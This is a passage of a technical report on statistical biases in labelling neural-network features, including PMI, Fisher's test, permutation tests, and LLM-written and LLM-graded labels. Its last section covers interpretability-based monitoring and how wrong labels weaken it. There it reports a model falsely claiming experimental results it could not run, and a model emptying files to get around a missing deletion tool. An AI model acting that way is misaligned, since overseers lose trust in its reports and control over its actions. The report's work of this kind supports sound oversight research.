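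Normalised PMI does not measure how much evidence there is for an association. It ranks the surname last here because the surname covers only one of the feature's 1,000 active inputs. If a feature were active on only 10 of a million excerpts, a surname that occurred once, in one of those 10 by coincidence, would score 0.833. A label true of 20 excerpts, including 5 of the 10 active ones, would score 0.830. Yet those five matches would be overwhelming evidence of a real association, since only 0.0002 would be expected by chance. With 5,000 unrelated candidate labels that each occur once, about one such feature in 20 would have a coincidental match.

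### Smoothing the frequencies of contexts

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, took a correction from word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. During training, word2vec compares real contexts with random ones, and it draws the random ones after raising each context's count to the power 0.75. Levy and colleagues used the same adjusted frequencies in PMI. For a label, the adjusted base rate is

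count(label)^0.75 / sum of count^0.75 over all labels

Context distribution smoothing makes rare contexts look more common than they are, which lowers their PMI. It raised performance by more than three points per task on average in tests of how well word vectors capture similarity and analogy. Levy and colleagues suspect that the gain comes partly from reducing PMI's bias towards rare words, which they call its "Achilles' heel".

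The sum in the denominator is the same for every feature label, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest of the formula is log recall minus 0.75 times the log of the base rate, which is weighted PMI with λ = 0.75. Smoothing therefore gives recall a quarter of the weight at any sample size. This puts "drug dosages" first among the four labels, but the surname still ranks above "medicine".

Smoothing also offers limited protection in small samples. In the example with 15 images of dogs, a rare label with one chance hit scored higher than "dog" whenever λ was above about 0.54, so it would score higher here too. One inflated value is a small part of a word vector, but a labelling program keeps only the highest value, so it needs stronger protection.

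*Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) presents context smoothing and Pantel and Lin's discount as two remedies for the same bias. For choosing one feature's label, they are almost opposites. The discount depends on the number of examples, so its effect disappears as the sample grows, but context smoothing depends only on proportions and has an effect at any sample size.

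### Fisher's exact test

Another approach keeps the score and asks whether chance could have produced it. Fisher's exact test does this for a single label. It keeps the totals at the edges of the table fixed and calculates the probability of each possible number of hits if label and activity are unrelated. For a label that is true on T of N inputs and a feature that is active on K of them, the probability of exactly k hits is

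T! (N − T)! K! (N − K)! / [ N! k! (T − k)! (K − k)! (N − T − K + k)! ]

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed number of hits upwards. Unlike the usual G² test, this test uses no approximation, so it is valid for rare labels. For the surname, the p-value is exactly 0.001.

Fisher's test was once impractical for large samples because it uses factorials, but it can now run quickly. Moore computes the logarithms of the factorials with an accurate approximation and gets each probability from the previous one by a short multiplication. The complete analysis of the Canadian text took 66.7 minutes with Fisher's test and 57.4 minutes with estimates from G².

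P-values are a poor way to rank labels. They are below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for "drug dosages", below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ for "medicine" and below 10⁻²⁵⁰ for "insulin dosages". This is the same order that G² gives, and it likewise favors broad labels over narrow ones. Ordinary software would also round the first two p-values to zero and report a tie. The test is more useful for rejecting labels. With 5,000 candidates, the standard Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 5,000, so a label needs a p-value below 0.00001 to pass. The surname fails and the other three labels pass.

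### Moore's procedure for any score

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false positive, which can be too strict if we are willing to accept a few. Moore instead estimates what share of the labels above a threshold are there by chance. The calculation for words that occur once was the simplest case, and the general procedure extends it to labels of every frequency:

1. Group the candidate labels by how many inputs they are true on.
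2. For each group, find the smallest number of hits that would take a label over the threshold.
3. Use Fisher's test to find the probability that an unrelated label gets that many hits, and multiply it by the number of labels in the group.
4. Add up the results, and divide by the number of labels that actually passed.

Suppose the candidate set for the example feature has 5,000 labels that are true on one excerpt, 5,000 that are true on two and 10,000 that are true on ten. A threshold of 9 bits of PMI corresponds to a precision of 0.512. Labels true on one excerpt pass with one hit, so chance should again produce five of them. Labels true on two excerpts need two hits, and chance should produce only 0.005 of them. Labels true on ten need six hits, which practically never happens by chance. If 40 labels pass, the estimated share of noise is about 12.5 percent, nearly all of it from labels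 true on one excerpt.

The procedure can therefore replace an arbitrary cut-off with a calculated one. In this example, requiring two hits would remove almost all the noise, and requiring five would only remove more good labels. Moore's results show a similar pattern. With a threshold of 14 on half of G², just low enough to admit pairs of words that each occurred only once, and together, the estimated noise was 0.137 percent. Raising the threshold to 15 excluded these pairs and reduced the estimate to 0.0035 percent.

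The results also show why the exact test is necessary. When Moore estimated the p-values from G² instead, his estimate of the noise at the threshold of 14 was too low by a factor of about eight.

The procedure assumes that nearly all the candidates are unrelated to the feature, as was true of Moore's 3.5 billion possible word pairs. If a program takes its candidates from the active inputs, many will have a real association with the feature, and the procedure will overestimate the noise. The procedure also treats inputs as independent, so it would accept the surname from the clinical report.

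### Shuffling the data and repeating the search

A permutation test can handle both related inputs and a complicated method of choosing labels. It shuffles the activations so that any real link between them and the texts disappears. The program then chooses a label from the shuffled data exactly as from the real data, and records the winning score. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of winning scores that are at least as high as the score from the real data, counting the real data as one of the shuffles.

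The program has to repeat the whole search in every shuffle. If we recompute only the surname's score each time, it will get 9.97 bits in one shuffle out of 1,000, and its p-value will be about 0.001. That would be correct if somebody had chosen the surname before looking at the data, but the program chose it as the best of many candidates. If 5,000 of those are unrelated one-off labels, some label will score 9.97 bits in more than 99 percent of shuffles, so the p-value is more than 0.99. The same rule applies to every other choice that depended on the data, such as the value of λ or a list of candidates drawn up after reading the active inputs.

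PMI is unsuitable as the score for this test because no label can have a PMI above 9.97 bits for this feature, and nearly every shuffle reaches that value, so no label could pass. With G² as the score, the best one-off label in a shuffle scores only 13.8, while "drug dosages" scores 10,480. "Medicine" and "insulin dosages" would also pass, because a permutation test can show that a label is associated with the feature but not that it has the right breadth.

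Shuffling whole documents solves the problem of related excerpts. Suppose the million excerpts come from 50,000 documents of 20 excerpts each, and the feature is active on every excerpt of 50 documents and on no others. If we shuffle documents, the chance that all 20 excerpts of the clinical report end up active is 50 in 50,000, or 0.001. If we treated the excerpts as independent, it would be 10⁻⁶⁰. If documents differ in length, the program could exchange activations only between documents of similar length.

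*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the researchers searched over features instead of labels. They looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of inputs, and found a difference of 31.55. They then assigned the inputs to the groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These differences averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, which gives a p-value below 0.005.

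The choice of score mattered there too. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation made the random assignments look better than the real one, because under random assignment the standard deviation was mostly noise. The feature with the largest difference ranked only fifteenth by the researchers' main score. The feature ranked first had a difference of 11.87, still far above what the random assignments usually produced.

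The main disadvantage of shuffling is the amount of computation it requires. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. A Bonferroni correction for 65,000 features would require p-values below about 0.0000008, and therefore some 1.3 million shuffles for every feature.

### Mutual information adjusted for chance

Shuffled data can also correct the upward bias of average mutual information. The standard adjustment subtracts the average that chance would produce and rescales the result:

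adjusted score = (estimate − chance average) / (maximum − chance average)

An unrelated label then scores 0 on average, whatever the sample size or number of categories, and a perfect label scores 1. Romano and colleagues extend the adjustment for chance to any measure of dependence. Among other uses, they apply it to random forests, which build decision trees by repeatedly picking the variable that best separates the data. The adjustment improved how the forests ranked variables, a task much like choosing a label from a list.

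The average mutual information expected by chance can come from shuffling the data or from the exact probabilities in Fisher's test. Either method is safer than subtracting a fixed amount, a correction Steck reviews, because the fixed amount overcorrects the scores of rare labels.

For the four labels, the adjustment changes almost nothing, so "medicine" still scores well above "insulin dosages". The adjustment matters more in small samples, or when some labels make finer predictions than others.

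Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the chance scores, which can mislead for rare labels. Most shuffles give the surname a score close to zero, so the standard deviation is small and a single match is many standard deviations above the average. The surname's G² is about 32 standard deviations above its chance average, even though a match like this happens once in every 1,000 shuffles.

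### Which labelling methods use these corrections

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect limit the advantage of rare labels only through λ, because their scores contain no term for the number of examples supporting a label. CLIP-Dissect's soft version sets λ = 1, which removes this limit.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) combine several of the corrections in *ConceptTracer*, an interactive tool that links individual neurons to concepts from a fixed list. They demonstrated it on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records of hospital emergency department visits. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels, such as "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock".

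The tool gives each neuron-concept pair two scores. The first is normalised mutual information, and the second is the concept's share of the neuron's total mutual information across all concepts. To test the scores, the tool shuffles the visits but keeps each visit's codes together, so related diagnoses stay related. It then compares each real score with the highest scores from the shuffled data, which accounts for the search across many pairs. A Bonferroni correction combines the two p-values. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significant on both scores.

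Knauer and colleagues also dropped every concept with a prevalence below 100, because many of the detailed codes occurred in only one or a few visits. This left 354 concepts at the most detailed level, 282 at the middle level and 24 at the broadest.

Two problems remain. The visits are not fully independent, since the test data contain 88,287 visits by 65,169 patients, and returning patients probably have some of the same diagnoses. Shuffling patients instead of visits would be safer. The second score also depends on the list of concepts. Significant pairs at the broadest level formed a separate cluster with higher values, which Knauer and colleagues attribute to how they normalise the score. The score is therefore not a fair way to choose between "heart failure" and "diseases of the circulatory system" as a label, and the permutation test was not designed for this choice either.

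*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) tests similar scores with formulas instead of shuffles. It ranks all the neurons by their mutual information with a concept and treats a neuron's position as its p-value, so the top 5 percent of neurons will always have p-values of 0.05 or less, even for a concept that the network does not represent. The formula for the second score assumes that a neuron's results for different concepts are independent, which is false when one concept contains another, as "drug dosages" contains "insulin dosages".

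*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used its permutation test to find features that distinguish two groups of inputs, a step that comes before labelling. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which is also about choosing features, warns that most discoveries may be false when researchers test all 32,000 features of a sparse autoencoder without correction, and that interpretability research lacks principled methods for this problem.

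The Model-X knockoffs method creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals, but carry no extra information about the outcome. A real feature should predict the outcome better than its copy. The number of copies that beat their originals gives an estimate of how many discoveries are false, much as Moore's expected counts do. If the joint distribution of the features is known, the method guarantees a limit on the average share of false discoveries. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to estimate that distribution, which is difficult with so many features.

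### The corrections compared

A method that chooses one label per feature should avoid both mistakes. It could rank candidates by a score that includes recall, such as normalised PMI or weighted PMI with a moderate λ, and then run a permutation test on the complete search. For the example feature, this procedure would choose "drug dosages" and still choose it with more data.

| Score or test | Bias removed | Bias left | Data needed |
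|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Most coincidences between rare labels and activity | Narrow labels; words repeated within one document | Number of hits |
| Pantel and Lin's discount | Part of the advantage of rare labels | Narrow labels; coincidences when no good label is available | Counts of hits, label and activity |
| Adding one half, or Bayesian shrinkage | Inflated ratios from small expected counts | Narrow labels, once the sample is large | Observed and expected counts |
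| Normalised PMI | Most of the preference for narrow labels | Coincidences, above all for rare features | Counts large enough to trust |
| Context smoothing | Part of the preference for narrow labels | Coincidences in small samples | Reliable recall and label frequencies |
| Fisher's exact test | Errors from approximate p-values | Preference for broad labels if used for ranking; effect of many candidates | All four cells, from independent inputs |
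| Moore's procedure | Underestimated noise among many candidates | Whatever the chosen score prefers; related inputs | Frequencies of all candidates, including rejected ones |
| Permutation of the whole search | Luck in choosing the best candidate; related inputs, if whole documents move together | Whatever the chosen score prefers | Activations, labels and document boundaries for every input |
| Mutual information adjusted for chance | Advantage of small samples and of labels with many categories | Preference for broad labels | A full table, plus shuffles or exact probabilities |

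## Labels written and scored by language models

Most methods for labelling a language model's features now show a second language model some texts that activate the feature and ask it for a short description, instead of calculating PMI or any other association measure. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of models made up of specialised subnetworks, calls this use of a second model common practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) reports that most evaluations of sparse autoencoders use one language model to write the labels and another to grade them.

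Having a language model write the labels removes one source of error. A model that reads ten texts about drug doses is unlikely to name the feature after a surname in one of them, however high the surname's PMI. But the models that write and grade the labels are both given small samples in which texts that activate the feature are far more common than in ordinary text, which reintroduces the base-rate problem.

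### What the writing model sees

The choice of examples affects how broad the label is. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that the strongest examples tend to produce concise, specific labels that miss much of the feature's weaker activity. Examples from the whole range of activations can produce labels too broad to be meaningful. *SAE Interprets MoE* adds randomly chosen active texts to the strongest ones to avoid labels that only describe a repeated phrase, the problem Wu and colleagues reported.

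*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labels with an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The paper attributes the low recall to labels that mainly reflected the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages. This error has a different cause from PMI's, since the model writing the label is never shown the activity that the label misses.

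Some researchers also show the label-writing model excerpts on which the feature is inactive. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, include a random selection of these in the prompt. For the example feature, this would do little to help the model choose between "medicine" and "drug dosages". Only about 2 percent of inactive excerpts are about medicine, so a random sample of ten would have about an 82 percent chance of including none of them.

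### Simulation and detection

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation scoring in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model reads a feature's label and a text, then predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all tokens in the sample.

Detection scoring gives the grading model an easier task. The model reads the label and several whole texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from those that don't. Fuzzing, a related method, marks some tokens in each text, and the model judges whether they are the ones the label describes.

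Researchers have moved away from simulation in large part because of its cost. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, estimated in July 2024 that simulation would cost $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If its label were "the word 'stop'", a simulating model would predict activity on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation, because a small sample may contain few uses of "stop" in other contexts. EleutherAI concludes that simulation favours recall, and that detection and fuzzing have a similar problem because random inactive texts are a weak test of precision.

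### A sample that is half active

Suppose a grading model applies each of the four labels without error to a sample in which half of the texts are active. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active texts on which the label is true and the share of inactive texts on which it is false. These shares are 80 percent and 99.96 percent for "drug dosages", and 95 percent and 98.1 percent for "medicine".

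| Label | Balanced accuracy | F1 in the half-active sample | F1 over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "drug dosages" | 90.0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| B, "medicine" | 96.5% | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| C, "insulin dosages" | 54.5% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| D, a surname | 50.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

"Medicine" has the highest balanced accuracy, although the feature is active on only 5 percent of the excerpts that label describes. The label's 19,050 false positives barely lower its score because they are only about 2 percent of the 999,000 inactive excerpts. A sample of 50 inactive excerpts would contain about one false positive.

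Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem if the sample stays the same. "Drug dosages" scores much higher on F1 than "medicine" when all inputs are counted, but "medicine" scores higher in the half-active sample, where its precision appears to be 0.98. "Medicine" also has higher ordinary accuracy whenever active texts make up more than about 11 percent of the sample.

Current samples are well above that share. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, grades each label by accuracy on ten random texts, two of the most active texts, and two more chosen with probability proportional to activation. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, up to 64 of each. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also tests labels on active texts and random inactive ones.

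Random samples of text can expose a label that is true of most text. Paulo and colleagues report a detection score of only 0.68 for a label that began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". But a label such as "medicine" can be 20 times too broad for its feature and still be false on nearly every random text.

The grading model may also apply a vague label more narrowly than its literal meaning, which can raise the label's score. One label in the Kronecker study covered speech attribution, prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers", and had a detection score of 0.84. Almost any English text contains a prepositional phrase, so the label, taken literally, would match nearly all the inactive texts and score close to 0.5.

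A score's bias misleads people about how good finished labels are, and it also affects the labels themselves if a method uses the score to choose between them. Paulo and colleagues suggest using such scores as feedback for training models that write labels. Training on a balanced score could therefore teach a model to write "medicine" instead of "drug dosages".

### Half from the top

Simulation usually uses top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the inputs from the feature's strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how this sampling affects correlation, the best measure in their comparison, by taking 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 at random. They applied the two sanity tests described earlier, which make a correct label too narrow or too broad.

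| | Inputs sampled uniformly | Top-and-random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls when labels are missing | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Score falls when labels are extra | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| Score on neurons of known meaning | 0.88 | 0.66 |

With the top-and-random sample, correlation identified the correct labels of known neurons about as poorly as recall, which scored 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a sample full of strong activations makes any measure behave more like recall. If a neuron is active on 0.1 percent of inputs and its perfect label is broadened to cover twice as many, the added inputs are another 0.1 percent of the total. The 25 random inputs would include one of them only about 2.5 percent of the time. The sample's small size may account for part of the decline.

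Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, even when calculated over all the data, because it gives the active and inactive groups equal weight. Adding extra labels lowered the score for only 54 percent of neurons.

### High scores and poor labels: GPT-4's neuron descriptions

In an early audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that some labels GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons predicted activity poorly despite high simulation scores. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the labels for the top 0.6 percent of neurons.

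To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

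The low recall partly reflects a strict standard, since Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, and weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main pattern. The low precision is harder to explain this way. Each label's simulation score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is about 0.5, yet its score drops only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1 percent of texts contain it, the chance of that is about 0.5 percent.

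Researchers have since moved largely from neurons to sparse autoencoder features and from simulation to detection, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.50 don't describe current labels, but the sampling problem remains. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reexamined OpenAI's data for 400 neurons. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicted activity on every token of those five texts, without reading the label, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, while GPT-4's published simulations reached 0.160. In a sample of this kind, a predictor can get much of the available score by knowing which texts are active, without knowing which words in them matter.

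Current data can contain similar clues. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small mostly use excerpts centred on the most active token. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code and found no sign that the grading models relied on this clue.

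Chen also found good evidence that labels carry information. On passages cut at random points from web text, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given labels shuffled between features. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score achievable without the label.

### Texts written to fit the label

Huang and colleagues avoided the base-rate problem when estimating precision by starting with texts that fit the label. The example feature would be active on about one of 20 texts that fit "medicine", which is enough to show that the label is too broad. A random sample of inactive texts would need to be much larger to show this as clearly.

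Like the test with generated pictures in *CoSy*, a test that uses only such texts does not measure recall, so a label that is too narrow can pass. The generator may also write only the most typical cases.

Labels for wide sparse autoencoders may be especially likely to fail this test. *FADE* (2025) suggests that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, so texts written from a slightly inaccurate label may not activate the feature at all. Combining this test with a sample of the feature's active texts gives estimates of both precision and recall. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that uses its test results to revise several candidate labels. The agent could correct a label that is too narrow only if it also looks at active texts that the label doesn't cover.

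### Harder inactive examples

Another remedy is to choose inactive texts that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI proposed taking them from texts that activate features whose decoder directions in the sparse autoencoder are close to that of the feature under test.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports how scores in eight language models change when the inactive texts are similar to the active ones instead of random. For each randomly chosen feature, the grading model read up to 50 active texts and up to 50 inactive ones. The score was the probability that it rated an active text higher than an inactive one. When the language model Qwen wrote the labels and another, Mistral, graded them, the average score across the eight models was 0.79 with random inactive texts and 0.68 with similar ones. When Qwen and Mistral swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

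The choice of inactive texts also changed the comparison between models. With random inactive texts, labels for Gemma-2-9B features scored 0.83 and those for GPT-2 features scored 0.75. With similar texts, the same labels scored 0.68 for both models, so Gemma's advantage depended on the easier examples.

Harder examples can correct the ranking of the four labels or overcorrect it. Suppose all texts about drug dosages are medical. If the inactive half of the sample contains only medical texts, "medicine" is true of every one and its balanced accuracy falls from 96.5 to 47.5 percent, while "drug dosages" still scores 89 percent. But if the inactive half contains only texts about drug dosages, "drug dosages" is wrong on all of them and scores 40 percent. "Insulin dosages" then scores highest, at 53 percent, assuming that its texts are also about drug dosages.

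The similar texts therefore have to be chosen to test the part of the label that is in doubt. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a model of proteins, which are chains of units called residues. If a label names a kind of residue in a particular context, the paper measures how strongly the feature is associated with that context among residues of the same kind. A comparison with all residues would attribute to the context an effect that comes from the kind of residue.

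### Restoring the true activation rate

A sample can contain as many active texts as we like if the calculation corrects for them afterwards. For a feature that is active on a share p of all inputs,

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of inactive inputs on which the label is true. For "medicine" it is 0.019. With p = 0.001, the formula gives the true precision of 0.05, even if half of the sampled inputs are active.

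A small false-alarm rate is hard to estimate. With 50 random inactive texts, "medicine" would produce no false alarms about 38 percent of the time, and in those cases its corrected precision would be 1. "Drug dosages" has a false-alarm rate of 0.0004, so we would need about 2,500 inactive texts to expect one false alarm.

Importance sampling reduces the number of ratings needed by choosing informative inputs more often and giving each a smaller weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to labels for vision models. An image-text model first estimates which images a label is true of. The method then favours images where this estimate and the neuron's activation together contribute most to the correlation, but leaves every image some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven selection, it multiplies each rating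 by the image's probability under uniform sampling and divides by its probability under the method. The resulting estimates of the correlation were about as accurate as those from uniform sampling with 30 times as many images.

Reweighting also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader misjudges 1 percent of excerpts when applying "drug dosages" to the full million, the roughly 10,000 false "yes" answers would far outnumber the 800 true hits, and the label's precision would appear to be 0.07 instead of 0.67. The study measured an error rate of about 13 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

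To allow for such errors, the researchers used Bayes' theorem to combine several ratings, starting from a low probability that the label applies. If that probability is 1 percent and the error rate is 13 percent, one "yes" raises it to only 6 percent, while three independent ones raise it to 75 percent. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed for a given accuracy by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The correction assumes that raters err independently, which may not be true of repeated answers from one language model.

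### Averages over features

Researchers often average label scores over all the features in a sparse autoencoder, which raises a different base-rate problem. Smith and colleagues argue that a simple average gives too little weight to features that are often active. They imagine an autoencoder that would get an excellent average score because most of its features each detect one specific pair of words, even though a few uninterpretable features represent everything else.

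In a hypothetical set of 65,000 features, 64,900 are each active on one token in 100,000 and have labels that score 0.9. The other 100 are each active on half of all tokens and have labels that score 0.1. The simple average score is 0.90, but weighting each score by how often its feature is active gives 0.11, because an average token activates about 50 features with poor labels and fewer than one with a good label.

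Smith and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, where labels predicted activity less well for more frequent features. Simple averages showed no clear relation between interpretability and the number of features active at once, but weighted averages showed that nearly all the autoencoders became less interpretable as that number rose. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. Even an important feature contributes almost nothing to the weighted average if it is rare.

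Average scores can also be stable when the scores for individual features are unreliable. van der Ben and colleagues repeated the tests with different random draws of activating texts. For detection, stable differences between features accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in scores in one language model and 7 percent in another. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

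Neither kind of average corrects the individual label scores. Smith and colleagues still graded each label on a mixture of active and inactive texts, so a label as broad as "medicine" could score well and then receive extra weight if its feature was often active.

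## How biased labels mislead overseers

An overseer, someone who audits or monitors a model, can use feature labels in three ways. They can search the labels for a topic, such as deception, and study the matching features. They can read the labels of the features that were active while the model wrote a suspicious answer. They can also set an alarm on a feature, so that strong activity sends a transcript to a reviewer. A wrong label can make the search miss the right feature, misrepresent what the model was doing when it wrote the answer, or mislead the overseer about what the alarm will catch.

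### Labels in recent audits

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described alarms of this kind in its system card, or testing report, for the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to find matching features of a sparse autoencoder. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

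An alarm set at the 99th percentile goes off on about 1 percent of transcripts, however few of them contain deception. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive and the alarm catches 90 percent of those. In a million transcripts, it will go off about 10,000 times, and only 90 of those alarms will be correct. With 50 independent alarms set at the same threshold, about 39 percent of all transcripts would set off at least one. How overseers sort and read the flagged transcripts therefore matters at least as much as the alarms.

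Feature names also matter when people interpret what they find. In one episode, a bug left Claude Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Anthropic took the activity as a sign that the model represented its workaround as wrong, and worried that training on the episode could teach it to ignore such restrictions. If the feature were also active whenever a task goes badly, the episode would be much less worrying. The system card shows the feature's strongest examples beside the transcript, which helps a reader judge the name, but a reader can't tell from them how often the feature is active for other reasons.

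Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a method that doesn't use fixed labels. A natural language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations, generates a new explanation for the activation at each token. A Claude-based investigator compared these explanations with what the model had written, and people reviewed groups of its findings. In one coding session, the model wrote that one of its strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The explanations at those tokens described an invented experiment. The transcript alone shows that the report was false, so the explanations' accuracy matters only for the further claim that the model knew it was false.

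This method doesn't use a score to pick a permanent label, so PMI's preference for narrow labels doesn't affect it, but its explanations can still be wrong. The April system card warns that an earlier tool of this type could invent details, and it counts an explanation as solid evidence only if the same concept appears consistently, preferably at several tokens.

Overseers can reuse fixed labels. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one set of 65,536 features on several language models together and describe those features once. To audit a new model, they fit only a linear map from these features to the new model's activations. This saves work, but a wrong label would carry over into every later audit. Wu and Che treat the automatic descriptions as hypotheses and check them with new examples, altered prompts and interventions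 on the model.

### MILAN's search for face neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* contains an early audit that relied on labels from weighted PMI. Some researchers blur the faces in training images to protect privacy, and Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained on such images still develop neurons for faces. They used MILAN to label neurons in 12 image classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, and the same neurons in models trained on the ordinary version. They then manually inspected every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".

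*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the blurred ones. The finding that blurring doesn't remove face neurons is fairly secure, because only some of the 142 have to be genuine, and people looked at the images behind each label.

The size of the reduction, one third, is less certain. Nobody inspected neurons whose labels contained none of the five words, so the count would miss a face neuron labelled "people". MILAN's labels are short and often too general, so such misses are likely. The comparison would still be fair if MILAN missed the same share of face neurons in both groups. But it might have named 90 percent of the face neurons in the ordinary models and only 60 percent in the blurred ones, where neurons might combine faces with hair or clothing. Both groups would then have about 237 face neurons, and blurring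 would not have changed the number. The researchers could have checked for this by inspecting a random sample of the neurons that the word search rejected.

The audit also reports that several neurons in the blurred models seem to prefer female faces or Asian faces. Fifteen exemplar images per neuron can suggest such a preference but are too few to establish it. If half of the faces in the reference images were women's and no neuron had a preference, the probability that at least 12 of a neuron's 15 images show women would be 1.8 percent. Two or three of the 142 neurons would then look like detectors of female faces by chance. Testing the neurons on a separate set of faces, balanced by sex and ethnicity, would show which preferences are real.

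### What an overseer would wrongly believe

The example feature, which is active on 1,000 of a million excerpts, shows how each bias leads to a different mistake.

| Label | Mistaken belief | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| C, "insulin dosages" | When the feature is active, the text is about insulin doses | 910 of the 1,000 active excerpts are about something else |
| B, "medicine" | Medical text activates the feature | 19,050 of the 20,000 medical excerpts leave it inactive |
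| D, a surname | The feature tracks a particular person | 999 of the 1,000 active excerpts don't contain the name |

Because PMI favours narrow labels, it selects "insulin dosages" for the feature. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model recognises questions about dangerous doses of painkillers. Searching the labels for "painkiller" won't find this feature, although it is active on 65 percent of the excerpts about doses of drugs other than insulin. The auditor could conclude that the model has no feature for recognising such questions. If the feature were active in a suspicious answer about morphine, its label would suggest that the model was representing diabetes, or that the feature was noise.

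The label "medicine" wins when a method ignores false alarms or tests labels on a sample where the feature is active in half the examples, as detection scoring often does. An auditor who believed the label and found the feature inactive on a medical answer might think the model had failed to recognize the subject. Someone who used the feature to flag medical advice would miss 95 percent of it, and could mistake the lack of flags for evidence that the model rarely gives such advice.

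The surname is a coincidence in a small sample, and a more alarming coincidence would waste more of reviewers' time. If the single excerpt had been about nerve gas, the feature would be labeled "nerve gas" and be active on one excerpt in 1,000, almost always in harmless text about drug doses. Reviewers would have to investigate before they found that nothing was wrong.

A few such labels would be enough to cause regular false alarms. If 13 of 65,000 features had alarming labels by coincidence and each was active on 0.12 percent of tokens, a 100-token answer would contain an average of 1.6 activations of these features.

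An overseer's own search makes biased labels more misleading. Someone who reads the labels of 80 active features at each of 100 tokens has up to 8,000 chances to find one that fits a suspicion. Picking the label that fits best introduces the same kind of bias as keeping the highest of many noisy scores. Overseers can reduce this bias by writing down, before reading any labels, which concepts would count as evidence, and by reading the labels for some ordinary answers in the same way.

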